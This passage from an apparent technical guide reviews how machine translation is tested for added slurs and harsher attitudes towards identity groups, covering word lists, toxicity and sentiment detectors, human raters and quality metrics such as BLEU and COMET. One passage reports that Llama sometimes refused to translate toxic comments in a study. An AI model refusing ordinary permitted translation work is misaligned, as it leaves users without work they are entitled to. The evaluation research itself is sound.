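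The method did not work for every language. The researchers left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because the software could not reliably split their text into words. They dropped seven more, including Japanese and Korean, over problems with word alignment, and two because the lists contained too many words offensive only in some contexts. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on Meta's system for translating speech and text, excluded Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese from a similar test for related reasons. It is therefore safer for testers to have a native speaker read a downloaded list before they use it.

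### How often the insults appeared

None of the English sentences contained a listed word, so the researchers counted every match in a translation as added. On average, 0.36% of translations contained a match. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of these six are low-resource languages, which have little translated text for training. However, a language's rate did not correlate with its general translation quality as measured by chrF.

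The published rates range from 0% to 5% across languages, partly because the researchers removed any language with a rate above 5%, on the grounds that its word list was faulty. This was probably right in most cases, but it means the test could not have found a language where the model's true rate was above 5%.

The nonsense-word axis had the highest rate, at 3.0%, followed by sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%). "Queer", "gay", "lesbian" and words ending in "-sexual" often had toxic translations. The ability terms with the worst results were either general ones like "disabled" or phrases containing "disability", "injury" or "impaired".

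Translations added slurs and insults twice as often for the nonsense words as for the sexual orientation terms, although the nonsense words name no group to be prejudiced against. This supports the suspicion that an unfamiliar label can make a translation harsher without any learned hostility, but only weakly, because the axis has just eight words and some of them have meanings. Several exist in English slang, and "doff", which had an especially high rate, is spelled much like a South African slang word for "stupid". A repeat of the test would be more reliable with more invented words, none of which resembles real slang.

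The rate for an axis also pools all the terms on it, so the 1.5% for sexual orientation covers both "gay" and "straight". Counting the matches for each descriptor would separate them.

### One word, several hundred sentences

Even a word that the model often mistranslates does not become toxic every time. The paper gives these counts for "queer":

| Target language | Toxic translations of "queer" | Approximate share of its sentences |
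|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 374 | 48% |
| French | 218 | 28% |
| Basque | 201 | 26% |
| Catalan | 24 | 3% |

A tester who tried "queer" in one Catalan sentence would probably have found nothing wrong. The rest of the sentence affects the translation, as it did in WeChat. In HolisticBias, templates that express hatred of a group had the most matches, and templates that express love also had more than neutral ones. A test set should include hateful, loving and neutral sentences.

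A drawback of the repetition is that one word can have a large effect on the toxicity rate. The French counts suggest that "queer" alone accounts for about a quarter of the toxic French translations. A developer could lower the French rate considerably by fixing that word, without changing how hundreds of other descriptors are translated. Testers should therefore report how many different descriptors had a toxic translation, as well as how many sentences did.

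Word alignment traced the toxic word to the descriptor, which names the group, in 75.6% of the toxic translations. It traced the word to the template in 17.4% and to the noun in 7.0%. The toxic word could be a mistranslation or an invention with little basis in the source, and the same paper uses source contribution and the instability of translations to tell these apart.

Some languages differ from the average, including three of the six with the highest rates. In Luo and Yoruba, most toxic words came from the template, nearly always from "worst" in sentences of the form "I think … are the worst". In Southwestern Dinka, more than half came from the noun. High totals in these languages are therefore poor evidence that the model degrades particular identities.

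### Checking the matches by hand

A listed word can be harmless in context, so for each of eight target languages or scripts, a native speaker read every match and marked the false alarms. To look for insults that the list had missed, evaluators also read up to 300 unmatched translations per language, drawn from the axes, templates and nouns with the most matches.

| Target language | Matches | False alarms | Missed words in the sample |
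|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% | 0 of 255 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% | 7 of 279 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% | 0 of 271 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% | 0 of 273 |
| French | 898 | 0.1% | 8 of 276 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0% | 0 of 279 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% | 0 of 280 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | none to check | 2 of 280 |

The paper reports false alarm rates below 1% for five languages. In one of these, Traditional Chinese, the search found no matches, so only the other four provide evidence that the lists are accurate. Because the rates differ so much between languages (0% in Spanish but 59.2% in Simplified Chinese), the raw totals for two languages aren't comparable until someone has read the matches.

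The share of matches that are false alarms also depends on the sentences being translated. The researchers ran the same model and lists on FLORES-200, a standard test set of formal sentences, and 32 of the 37 matches across the eight languages were false alarms. In Kinyarwanda, the false alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 82.6%, because there were far fewer real insults to find and accidental matches made up most of the total. A better translation system will also produce fewer real faults, so a larger share of the matches will be false and reading them will become more important.

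In the check for misses, evaluators could mark a word only if it was a variant of a listed word, such as a missing plural. They were instructed to ignore anything else they found toxic. They would therefore not have counted an insult that was absent from the list in every form, or a demeaning sentence made of polite words. The zeros in the last column mean only that evaluators found no missing variants of listed words in the sample.

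Even by this narrow standard, the French figure is a concern. The evaluators found words that the search had missed in 2.9% of the sample, whereas the search had flagged only 0.19% of all French translations. The sample came from the riskiest sentences, so the higher rate does not apply to the whole set. But if a tenth of the set had that rate, the search would have missed more translations containing such words than it flagged.

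Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, measured more broadly how much toxic language the word lists miss. Human annotators labelled speech clips in 30 languages as toxic or not, and the researchers ran the lists on automatic transcripts. On average, only 17% of the clips that the lists flagged were toxic, and the lists found only about 35% of all toxic clips. They caught more than 80% of profanities but did badly on hate speech, threats and bullying. Errors in the transcripts may have lowered these figures, and the researchers had selected clips that were likely to be toxic, so the figures don't apply directly to translated text.

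In English, "stupid" and "fool" caused many of the false alarms, since annotators often did not consider these words toxic. These matches are still worth keeping when looking for attitude shifts, because adding even a mild insult, such as "stupid", to a translation of "I am a disabled parent" makes it more negative.

### Detectors that score the whole sentence

Newer detectors score the whole sentence instead of looking for particular words. A multilingual model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier, trained on sentences labelled by people, estimates how likely the sentence is to be toxic. In principle this can catch a threat or an insult that contains no listed word. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained such a detector, also called MuTox. On the transcripts it scored 0.38 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared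 with 0.19 for the word lists.

Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) used both methods on NLLB-200 in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*. They built a new version of HolisticBias with human translations in seven languages, including Hindi, which the earlier study had to leave out. With the word lists, they counted a machine translation as adding toxicity only if it had more toxic words than both the source and the human translation. This helps with descriptors like "trailer trash", which is already an insult in English, so a faithful translation may need a listed word.

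The highest rate for any language was 1.7% with the lists and 2.3% with MuTox. In translations from English, ability had the highest rate of any axis, whereas in the earlier study it was well behind sexual orientation. The two studies differ in languages, descriptors and counting rules, any of which could explain the change. A ranking of groups from one study therefore doesn't reliably predict which group another system's translations will insult most.

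*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent detector, OmniTOX, which was built to cover 1,600 languages and tested on 30. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random toxic sentence higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1. OmniTOX averaged 0.86 and MuTox 0.80, but OmniTOX's results ranged from 0.97 in the best language to 0.66 in the worst. There is no direct evidence of how well it works in the other roughly 1,570 languages.

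Some languages get higher toxicity scores than others even when the sentences are harmless. To correct for this, Alastruey and colleagues subtract the average score of harmless sentences in each language before comparing the translation with its source:

added toxicity = (translation's score − average for target language) − (source's score − average for source language)

They flag a translation if it meets two conditions. The result must be above a threshold set so that about 5% of harmless pairs would exceed it, and the detector must give the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic. The second condition removes cases where both scores are tiny and the difference between them means little.

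They used this method to compare four translation models in 207 languages. Gemma 3 is a general language model from Google, and the two OMT models are Meta's new translation systems.

| Model | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3B | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.25% | 0.06% |

All three newer models did better than NLLB-200 when translating into English, and there was hardly anything to flag in their translations from English. But the test sentences came from BOUQuET, a general collection of harmless text not designed to name minority groups. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that BOUQuET may be unlikely to trigger added toxicity, and they suggest the dataset by Tan and colleagues as a better choice for future work. The low rates are good news for ordinary text, but they are weak evidence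 of how often Gemma 3 would turn "queer" into a slur.

Recent systems still produce severe cases. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations by large language models from languages with very little training data. When translating from Dinka and Kanuri, the models often invented text with little or no connection to the source, especially in medical conversations. Some of the invented or badly mistranslated text was racist, sexist or violent. The study gives no rate for such content because its analysis of the errors was preliminary. It shows that testers should include translation from such languages into English, which HolisticBias cannot test because its source sentences are in English.

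### Problems that the new detectors bring

If a word list flags a sentence, the tester can see which word matched and decide whether it belongs on the list. A trained detector returns only a score, which may be biased. *No Language Left Behind* uses word lists partly because earlier research found that classifiers wrongly associated the language of underrepresented groups with toxicity. Smith and colleagues also used HolisticBias to find bias in a classifier for offensive text.

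If a detector gives a higher toxicity score to any sentence containing the French word for "lesbian", good translations will appear to add toxicity. Subtracting the source sentence's score helps if the English word raises that score equally, but it may not. A tester can check by running the detector on human translations of the same sentences, such as those from Tan and colleagues. If it flags many good translations about one group, its results for that group are not usable.

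Another option is to translate the output back into English and use an English detector. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) studied this approach for moderating online comments in 17 languages. It worked better than the best available detector for the original language in 13 of the 16 languages where that detector had not been trained on similar data. Where such training data existed, it worked better in only three of seven. The benefit was greater for languages with more training text and better translation.

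This approach is riskier for testing a translation system, because the second translation can remove the fault the tester is looking for, for instance by turning a French slur back into plain "gay". It can also add a new insult. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) also warns against treating translation as a neutral step. At a minimum, the tester should use a different system for the second translation and have a native speaker read a sample of the first translations.

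A tester can also ask a language model whether a sentence is toxic. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters did worse at this than an older English classifier in six of seven low-resource languages, even though the classifier worked from translations. Larger and newer models may well do better. Llama also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. HolisticBias contains sentences that express hatred of a group, so a tester should expect some refusals and report them by identity, like other failures. Otherwise, a system that refuses to translate most hostile sentences about gay people could appear to translate them safely.

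### When a word search is enough

A word search works best as a first test across many languages, when the tester has no human translations and wants to find harm that hardly anyone would defend. It would probably have caught the anti-gay slurs in Google's word lists, and the WeChat slur too if the test included negative sentences. The search is easy to repeat after every update, and people need to read only the matches and a sample of the rest.

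Finding few added slurs or insults is weak evidence that a model avoids subtler shifts. Only 20 of NLLB-200's 472,991 translations into Simplified Chinese contained a toxic word once false alarms were excluded, yet on AmbGIMT the same model used harsher Chinese words for the labelled identities. The two tests used different sentences, but their results do not conflict. The Chinese word for "sly" is not a slur or an obscenity, so a toxicity list would not normally include it.

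The Instagram case would also be difficult to catch with a word list. News translations need the word "terrorist", so a list that included it would produce constant false alarms. A tester could still search for it in translations of greetings, prayers and short profiles, where there is no reason to use it.

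## Scoring whole sentences for sentiment and emotion

A translation can become more hostile without containing a slur, for example by dropping a negation or using a few slightly colder words. A search for insults misses such changes, and scoring a single describing word can miss them too. To catch them, a tester can score whole sentences with a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, or with an emotion classifier, which uses finer labels such as anger, fear or gratitude. Neither requires word alignment, so the test works on ordinary reviews, posts and articles.

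Comparing a source with its translation normally takes a classifier for each language, and the two classifiers may score the same sentiment differently. *Back-translation*, or translating the output back into the source language, lets one classifier score both texts, but the second translation can hide a change or add a new one.

Sentiment is also only a rough guide to attitude. "The neighbours tormented the gay man" is a negative sentence, but it isn't hostile to him. A lower score after translation is a reason to read the translation, which may be no harsher about anyone than the original.

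### A test on talks and news

Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, looked for a general shift in sentiment in three open translation systems: NLLB-200, Argos Translate and BERT2BERT. They used TED talk transcripts and news articles from Global Voices, in German, English, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese. NLLB-200 covered all five languages, and the other two covered fewer pairs.

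The comparison for each language pair used three versions of a text in the same language. With German and English, for example, these were the German text from the collection, a machine translation of the matching English text into German, and a back-translation, which is the German text translated into English and then back into German. The machine translation has gone through the system once and the back-translation twice, so comparing them helps show which direction caused a change.

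They measured the changes in three ways. One was the Wasserstein distance, which shows how far apart two sets of scores are. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to this:

W = average, over every cut-off t from 0 to 1, of |share of sentences scoring above t before − share scoring above t after|

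If every sentence's probability of being positive falls by 0.02, the distance is 0.02. For comparison, Huang and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, continue a sentence about a friend who was either a baker or an accountant. The continuations about bakers were more positive, and the distance between the two sets was 0.13.

Hartung and colleagues also ran paired t-tests to check whether the average change per sentence was larger than chance would explain. They used chi-squared tests to check the same for changes in the number of sentences with each label.

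Most of these tests found a significant difference, but the collections were so large, with up to 417,000 lines for one language pair, that even a tiny difference can be significant. For example, if the changes in sentences' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average change of only 0.001 would be significant with 300,000 sentences. The smallest collections, such as those pairing Hebrew with another language in Global Voices, gave fewer significant results.

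The distances were mostly small. For NLLB-200 on the TED talks, they were at most 0.024 in German, English, Spanish and Hebrew, but reached 0.08 in Chinese. The Chinese classifier may be partly responsible. Its developers trained it mainly on product and online course reviews, and it had no neutral label, so a small change in wording could move a sentence straight from positive to negative.

The shifts also had no consistent direction. On the TED talks, NLLB-200's translations between German and Hebrew became more neutral after one translation and less neutral after back-translation. On Global Voices, the same pair showed no clear shift. Only Argos Translate's German-to-English translations shifted in the same direction in both collections, becoming more neutral rather than more negative. Hartung and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm any bias.

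### How an average hides a shift

This null result does not contradict the evidence from paired sentences, because the talks and articles were not about identity groups in particular and the study did not compare groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that changing a person's name, or a word for their race, could affect how a system translated words with ambiguous sentiment.

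A small calculation shows how easily a corpus average can hide such an effect. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 sentences, 1% are about members of a minority. Translation lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.30 in every one of those 1,000 sentences and leaves the rest unchanged. The average for the whole collection falls by

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

and the Wasserstein distance is also 0.003. Most of the distances that Hartung and colleagues found for NLLB-200 on the TED talks were larger than this. A t-test would call the change significant, but it also found significant changes almost everywhere else.

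A realistic shift, in which only five in every hundred minority sentences became harsher, would be even harder to see. The overall average would fall by 0.00015, which is well within the range of chance. The average for the 1,000 minority sentences alone would fall by 0.015. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for that group would be about 0.006, so the shift would be barely detectable.

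A tester should therefore group the sentences by whom they describe before averaging any scores. In *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues designed a back-translation test of this kind. They built a set of names strongly associated with a race or ethnicity and a gender in the United States, and used it to compare translation quality between groups. Adding a sentiment score to this design would test for shifts in attitude.

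Even an average for one group can hide what happened to individual sentences. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) gives an example on a five-point scale. A gap of 0.12 between two groups could mean that 12 sentences in every hundred lose one point, or that three in every hundred flip from very positive to very negative. The reversals are more worrying, so the results should include a table of how many sentences moved from each label to each other label.

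### How much translation changes any text

All translation, including human translation, changes emotional wording to some extent. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) compared Russian texts with human English translations and with Google Translate's output. They counted words from lists of positive, negative and "epistemic" words (those that express certainty or doubt).

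One set of texts came from Russian presidents' press conferences at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015. The Russian transcripts contained fewer emotional words than is usual in Russian media, while both English versions contained about as many as is usual in English. A good human translation can therefore score differently for sentiment than its source just because it follows the habits of the target language.

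The other set consisted of three nineteenth-century novels. Comstock and colleagues report that Google Translate used a smaller variety of sentiment words than the human translators and repeated them more often, but only the result for epistemic words was statistically significant. The published totals also do not add up, and the counts for one novel show slightly more variety in the machine translation than in the human one.

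*Beyond Semantics* (Wiśniewski and Czudy, 2026) measured the loss of particular emotions in translation. Three small language models (EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, each with eight or nine billion parameters) translated 7,386 Reddit comments from English into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back. People had already labelled the comments with emotions. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 22 of these emotions, then measured how much worse the classifiers did on the back-translations.

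F1 fell by an average of 2.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the model, prompt and classifier. In the worst combinations, it fell by 21.8 points for desire, 17.5 for fear and 15.7 for anger. Even in the best combination, F1 for anger fell by almost ten points. These falls mean that the classifier agreed less often with the human labels, but they don't show whether the translations had become angrier or calmer.

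Asking the models to preserve "the emotions, tone, and intensity" of the text barely changed EuroLLM's score and slightly lowered the other two models' scores, but it changed the wording of 27% to 71% of the comments, depending on the model and language. In one case, EuroLLM translated a comment into Polish and back, producing "I'm so nervous!" with the plain prompt and "I am so angry!" with the prompt about emotions.

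Another of EuroLLM's errors shows a weakness of back-translation. "Sad… RIP" came back from Polish as "Garden… RIP", because *sad* is also the Polish word for an orchard. A tester who saw only the scores could not tell whether the emotion had disappeared because of this coincidence of spelling or because the translation had changed the tone.

*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared a published human translation of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian with translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model. Overall, the versions looked similar. About 33% of the words in the human translation appeared in a lexicon of emotional words, compared with 31% to 33% in the machine translations.

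The versions differed most in the most emotional sentences. Castaldo and colleagues picked the 20 most intense sentences in the human translation and checked whether each system came close to the same intensity. They report that the systems did so in only five or six sentences, or 38% to 46%. Those percentages would fit a total of 13 sentences rather than 20, but the systems matched fewer than half either way.

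They found a similar pattern when NLLB-200 and a small language model, TowerPlus, translated a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English. Both added emotional words, and their translations differed from each other mainly in emotional passages. The differences were modest, and no readers took part, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice them.

None of these three studies compared identity groups, so they show only the general loss that a comparison between groups has to allow for. The literary results also suggest testing with emotional sentences, because bland ones may show few changes of any kind.

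### When the classifier causes the shift

Comparing groups introduces a more serious problem because many sentiment classifiers, like some toxicity detectors, react to the identity term itself. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, tested four common sentiment tools on sentences such as "I am a [group] student". One was VADER, which Hartung and colleagues used for English. It scores text from −1 to +1 using a list of words with fixed values and some rules for combining them.

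For most of the neutral sentences, VADER gave an average score of −0.31 with disability terms and 0.03 with ordinary adjectives such as "tall". The other three tools, including Google's commercial service, also gave significantly lower scores to sentences about disability. TextBlob, one of these tools, scored "autistic" as negative but "autism" as neutral. If a back-translation changed "a student with autism" to "an autistic student", TextBlob would show a negative shift even though the sentence had become no harsher.

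Names can have a similar effect. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) put names from different countries into real tweets. Changing the name changed the scores from widely used classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive text. The scores were also related to the probability a language model assigned to the text, so an unfamiliar name may affect a classifier much as an unfamiliar label may affect a translation system.

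These reactions differ between languages, so they don't cancel out when the tester compares source and translation. Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, wrote English sentences about different groups, had people translate them into Chinese, Spanish, Italian and Hebrew, and scored all the versions with classifiers built on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R.

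The sentences "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" and "As an Asian woman, she feels hopeless" are negative in both English and Chinese, and human translators wrote the Chinese versions. The mBERT classifier labelled the first sentence positive in English and negative in Chinese, and the second negative in English and positive in Chinese. A tester who trusted these labels would wrongly conclude that the translation had made the attitude towards Black women more negative and the attitude towards Asian women more positive.

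The averages show the same problem. With XLM-R, English sentences about Black women scored 0.06 below the average for all the racial groups on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Chinese versions scored 0.15 below. A perfect translation from English into Chinese would therefore appear to make these sentences 0.09 more negative relative to the average. The classifiers also tended to favour the majority religion of each language's culture and the nationalities of countries where the language is official.

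*Bias Beyond English* also found that classifiers for Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish generally showed more gender or racial bias than English ones with the same design and amount of training data. A translation out of English could therefore seem to add bias that comes from the target-language classifier.

Using one multilingual classifier for both languages does not solve the problem. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained a multilingual model to rate English reviews and applied it to other languages. It was usually at least as biased as a classifier made for each language, and its average racial bias was never against the majority group.

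A lower score can also be correct. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that the usual Japanese translation of "foreigner" is *gaijin*, which has roughly the same meaning but more negative connotations. A lower score here would reflect a real shift, and the tester would have to decide whether the system could have used a less negative word.

All these classifiers are small and old by 2026 standards. The results do not show whether a current large language model would have the same biases when scoring sentiment, so anyone who uses one for this should check it the same way.

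### Separating the classifier from the translation

The simplest remedy is to mask the identity term. The tester translates the full sentence, then replaces the term with the same neutral word in every version before scoring. "The lesbian is a sly negotiator" and "The man is a shrewd negotiator" would become "The person is a sly negotiator" and "The person is a shrewd negotiator". Any remaining difference in score must come from the rest of the sentence. Masking has to come after translation, because otherwise the identity term can't affect the translation.

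*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) took this approach to text generation. It analysed generated sentences both with and without the prompt that named the group, because sentiment tools may add bias of their own.

Masking hides the fault if the system has replaced the identity term with a slur, so the tester should also score the unmasked sentence and check the term against a toxicity list. In languages with grammatical gender, the neutral word must also agree in gender with the words around it. In a Spanish sentence about a gay man, for example, "the man" is a safer replacement than "the person", which is grammatically feminine.

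As with toxicity detectors, a stronger control is to score human translations of the same sentences. Both translations are then in the target language, so one classifier can score them without back-translation. The tester calculates how far the machine's score is from the human's for each group, then compares the groups:

extra shift = (machine − human, for the minority group) − (machine − human, for the comparison group)

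| Sentences about | Human translation | Machine translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian women | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Straight women | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

With these invented scores, the extra shift is −0.06. The machine translations show a gap of 0.14, but the system can't be blamed for all of it because the human translations already show a gap of 0.08. That 0.08 could come from the classifier, the language or the human translators, who have biases too.

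Suitable human translations already exist for some groups, for example in AmbGIMT and in the dataset by Tan and colleagues. The sentences by Levy and colleagues cover race, religion, nationality and gender, but not sexual orientation or disability.

The control works best if the human and machine versions use the same identity term. If the human translator wrote "disabled person" and the system wrote "handicapped person", the two terms may affect the classifier's score differently. Combining the control with masking avoids this.

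### Asking bilingual readers

Classifiers can also miss changes that people notice. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020), a study of Arabic reviews, cites earlier research in which the sentiment of machine translations matched human labels only about 60% of the time. Classifiers still performed well on such translations, even though the errors clearly changed how people understood the text.

Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a similar finding from a 2023 study by Qian and colleagues. Google Translate failed to preserve the emotion in more than half of the emotional microblog posts in that study, which were translated between Chinese and English, often because of negations or words with several meanings. This is far worse than the fall of three to five points that Wiśniewski and Czudy found, but the systems, languages and texts all differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

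Classifiers sometimes agree well with people. Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between their automatic measures and human judgements, but they studied English text from language models, not translations. A tester should confirm that the scores also agree with human judgements in the target language before relying on them.

The best raters are bilingual speakers who belong to the group being described, because they are more likely than other readers to know whether a term is friendly, clinical or insulting in the target language. They can compare each translation with its source and mark whether it describes the person more negatively, less negatively or about the same. Several people should rate each sentence, since members of a group often disagree about words.

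The sample should mix machine and human translations without revealing which is which, so that readers do not judge one kind more leniently. It should include the sentences with the largest drops in score, to check whether the classifier was right to flag them, and a random selection of the others, to check what it missed. If readers find no harsher wording in 300 randomly chosen translations about one group, the true rate for similar sentences is probably below 1%. With only 30 translations, it could still be as high as 10%.

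## What COMET and other quality scores show and miss

Developers usually check a translation system with an automatic quality metric after each change. A single harsher word changes most of these scores very little, and a sharp drop in the score for one identity may have nothing to do with attitude. Developers therefore also need word lists or sentiment tests to detect when translations become harsher about someone.

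### How the metrics produce a score

Most metrics compare the system's output with a *reference translation*, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts the words and short runs of words that the two have in common. In its usual form, p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for runs of two, three and four words:

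BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose a 20-word output matches the reference except for one adjective in the middle. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match are then 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, which gives a BLEU score of 0.86. The score is the same whether the system wrote "sly", "astute" or "purple" in place of "shrewd", because BLEU counts only exact matches. If the wrong word comes last, the score is 0.95 because fewer runs contain it.

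METEOR also counts two words as a match if they have the same stem or are synonyms in a dictionary called WordNet. Its newer versions give less weight to grammatical words, which can include "not".

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then measures how similar the embeddings in the output are to those in the reference. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, and opposites often do, since people write both "the food was great" and "the food was terrible". In an invented example, 19 words match perfectly and the remaining pair, "great" and "terrible", has a similarity of 0.70. The average is 0.985, which suggests an almost perfect translation.

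COMET is a family of metrics trained on human ratings. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that developers train a multilingual language model to predict the rating a person gave a translation, usually from 0 to 100. The model takes the source text, the translation being scored and a reference translation as input. CometKiwi works the same way but without the reference, which makes it a form of *quality estimation*. The versions Chen and colleagues used on AmbGIMT give scores between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100.

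COMET could in principle learn to treat a harsher word as a serious error, but its training data makes this difficult. Each rating covers a whole passage and does not identify which words lowered it. COMET also condenses each sentence into a single list of numbers before it predicts a score, which mixes the effect of one adjective with that of every other word. Raters may not count "sly" in place of "cunning" as an error, since a professional translator could defend it. The score will therefore probably change little when a word becomes harsher, but only a test can show how much.

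### Tests on reviews and tweets

Saadany and Orăsan (2021) tested BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore by changing single words in 100 restaurant reviews. In "But the staff was so horrible to us", for example, replacing "us" with "him" leaves the opinion intact, while replacing "horrible" with "nice" reverses it. On a scale of 0 to 100, each metric's average scores for the harmless and the reversing changes differed by at most three points. All three metrics gave much lower scores to nonsensical versions, so they could detect a badly broken sentence.

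Five annotators also checked 1,700 real tweets that Twitter's translation feature had translated. On the English tweets, the average BERTScore fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose, while METEOR scores hardly differed between good and bad translations. For Arabic and Spanish tweets translated into English, the gap between correct translations and those with a serious sentiment error was seven points for METEOR and eight for BERTScore.

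Averages like these hide some misleading individual scores. A correct translation that began "My love is like clouds" had a BERTScore of only 0.52 against a reference that began "Sweetie like clouds". Another translation turned "happiness" into "anger" and scored 0.89. Someone choosing translations by BERTScore could therefore reject a good one and keep one that reversed the author's feelings.

Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) compared the same three metrics with human judgement in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*. They started with about 7,000 tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, used a sentiment classifier to find likely mistranslations, and selected 300 whose only fault was in the sentiment. They then added 100 correct translations. Native speakers wrote reference translations by changing the output as little as possible,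 and rated from 1 to 10 how well each translation conveyed the sentiment.

The highest correlation between any metric and the human ratings was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BLEU's correlation was 0.16. In one example, the reference was "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" and the translation had "anger" in place of "happiness", but its BERTScore was 0.85. Another translation dropped "not" from a sentence saying that God would not forgive a terrorist. Its METEOR score was 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a correct translation.

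Three-quarters of these tweets had sentiment errors and no other faults, which is the hardest case for a general metric. The correlations would probably be higher on ordinary text, where bad translations usually have several faults at once. But the tweets are the more relevant test for attitude shifts, because the rest of the sentence is often correct in those cases too. Neither study tested COMET.

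### Correcting a score for sentiment

Saadany and colleagues proposed a correction that lowers any metric's score when the output and the reference differ in sentiment. It uses SentiWords, a list that gives about 155,000 English words a value from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

The method first sets aside the words that the two sentences share. For the words left over in each sentence, it calculates a weighted average of their sentiment values s₁, s₂ and so on, with stronger words counting for more:

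S = (|s₁| × s₁ + |s₂| × s₂ + …) / (|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

For example, if the leftover words have values of 0.1 and −0.7, S is (0.01 − 0.49)/0.8 = −0.6. A simple average would be −0.3, so the weighting limits how much a nearly neutral word offsets a harsh one.

The largest possible distance between the two sentences is 2, from −1 to +1. Halving the distance gives a penalty p between 0 and 1:

p = |S of reference − S of output| / 2

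corrected score = original score × (1 − p)

In the "anger" example, the sentences differ by only one word. "Happiness" has a sentiment value of 0.856 and "anger" has −0.669, so the distance is 1.525 and p is 0.76. The corrected BERTScore is 0.85 × (1 − 0.76), or about 0.20. When the differing words have the same sentiment value, p is zero and the score stays the same.

The correction raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.59 for BERTScore and from 0.16 to 0.33 for BLEU. This is a real improvement, but the test favoured the method because Saadany and colleagues chose tweets with sentiment errors, asked people to rate sentiment, and then added a penalty for differences in sentiment. They did not check whether the correction makes the scores worse on ordinary translations.

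The correction also failed in several kinds of cases. One system translated "I was saddened by him" as "I made him sad", which changes who is hurt but leaves the sentiment of the words almost unchanged. Another translated an insulting slang word as "sting", and the correction missed the lost aggression because both words have similar negative values.

The last example matters for slurs because a slur and a neutral identity term can differ greatly in how much they offend, and a general sentiment list may not have good values for either. If the list gives "lesbian" a negative value, the correction could even penalise a translation for using an acceptable term that differs from the reference. Before using the method, a tester should look up the value of every identity term and, if any are suspect, replace the terms with a neutral word.

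### What the tests of COMET found

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for weaknesses in COMET by using it to select translations. For each English or German sentence, a system generated 100 random translations into the other language, and the one COMET scored as most similar to the rest was selected. Errors that COMET barely penalises should appear often in the selected translations.

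When translations were chosen by their BLEU scores, 4.4% of the numbers in the test were wrong, compared with 7.2% or 16.6% for COMET, depending on the version. In another test, on German-to-English translations, replacing a noun with another noun lowered the COMET score by 0.320, while replacing a person's name lowered it by 0.122 and replacing a number lowered it by 0.064.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which translations with wrong numbers or names had lower ratings. This reduced the weakness but did not remove it. While reading the chosen translations, they also saw some polarity errors, in which the translation reverses a positive or negative meaning, but they did not count them.

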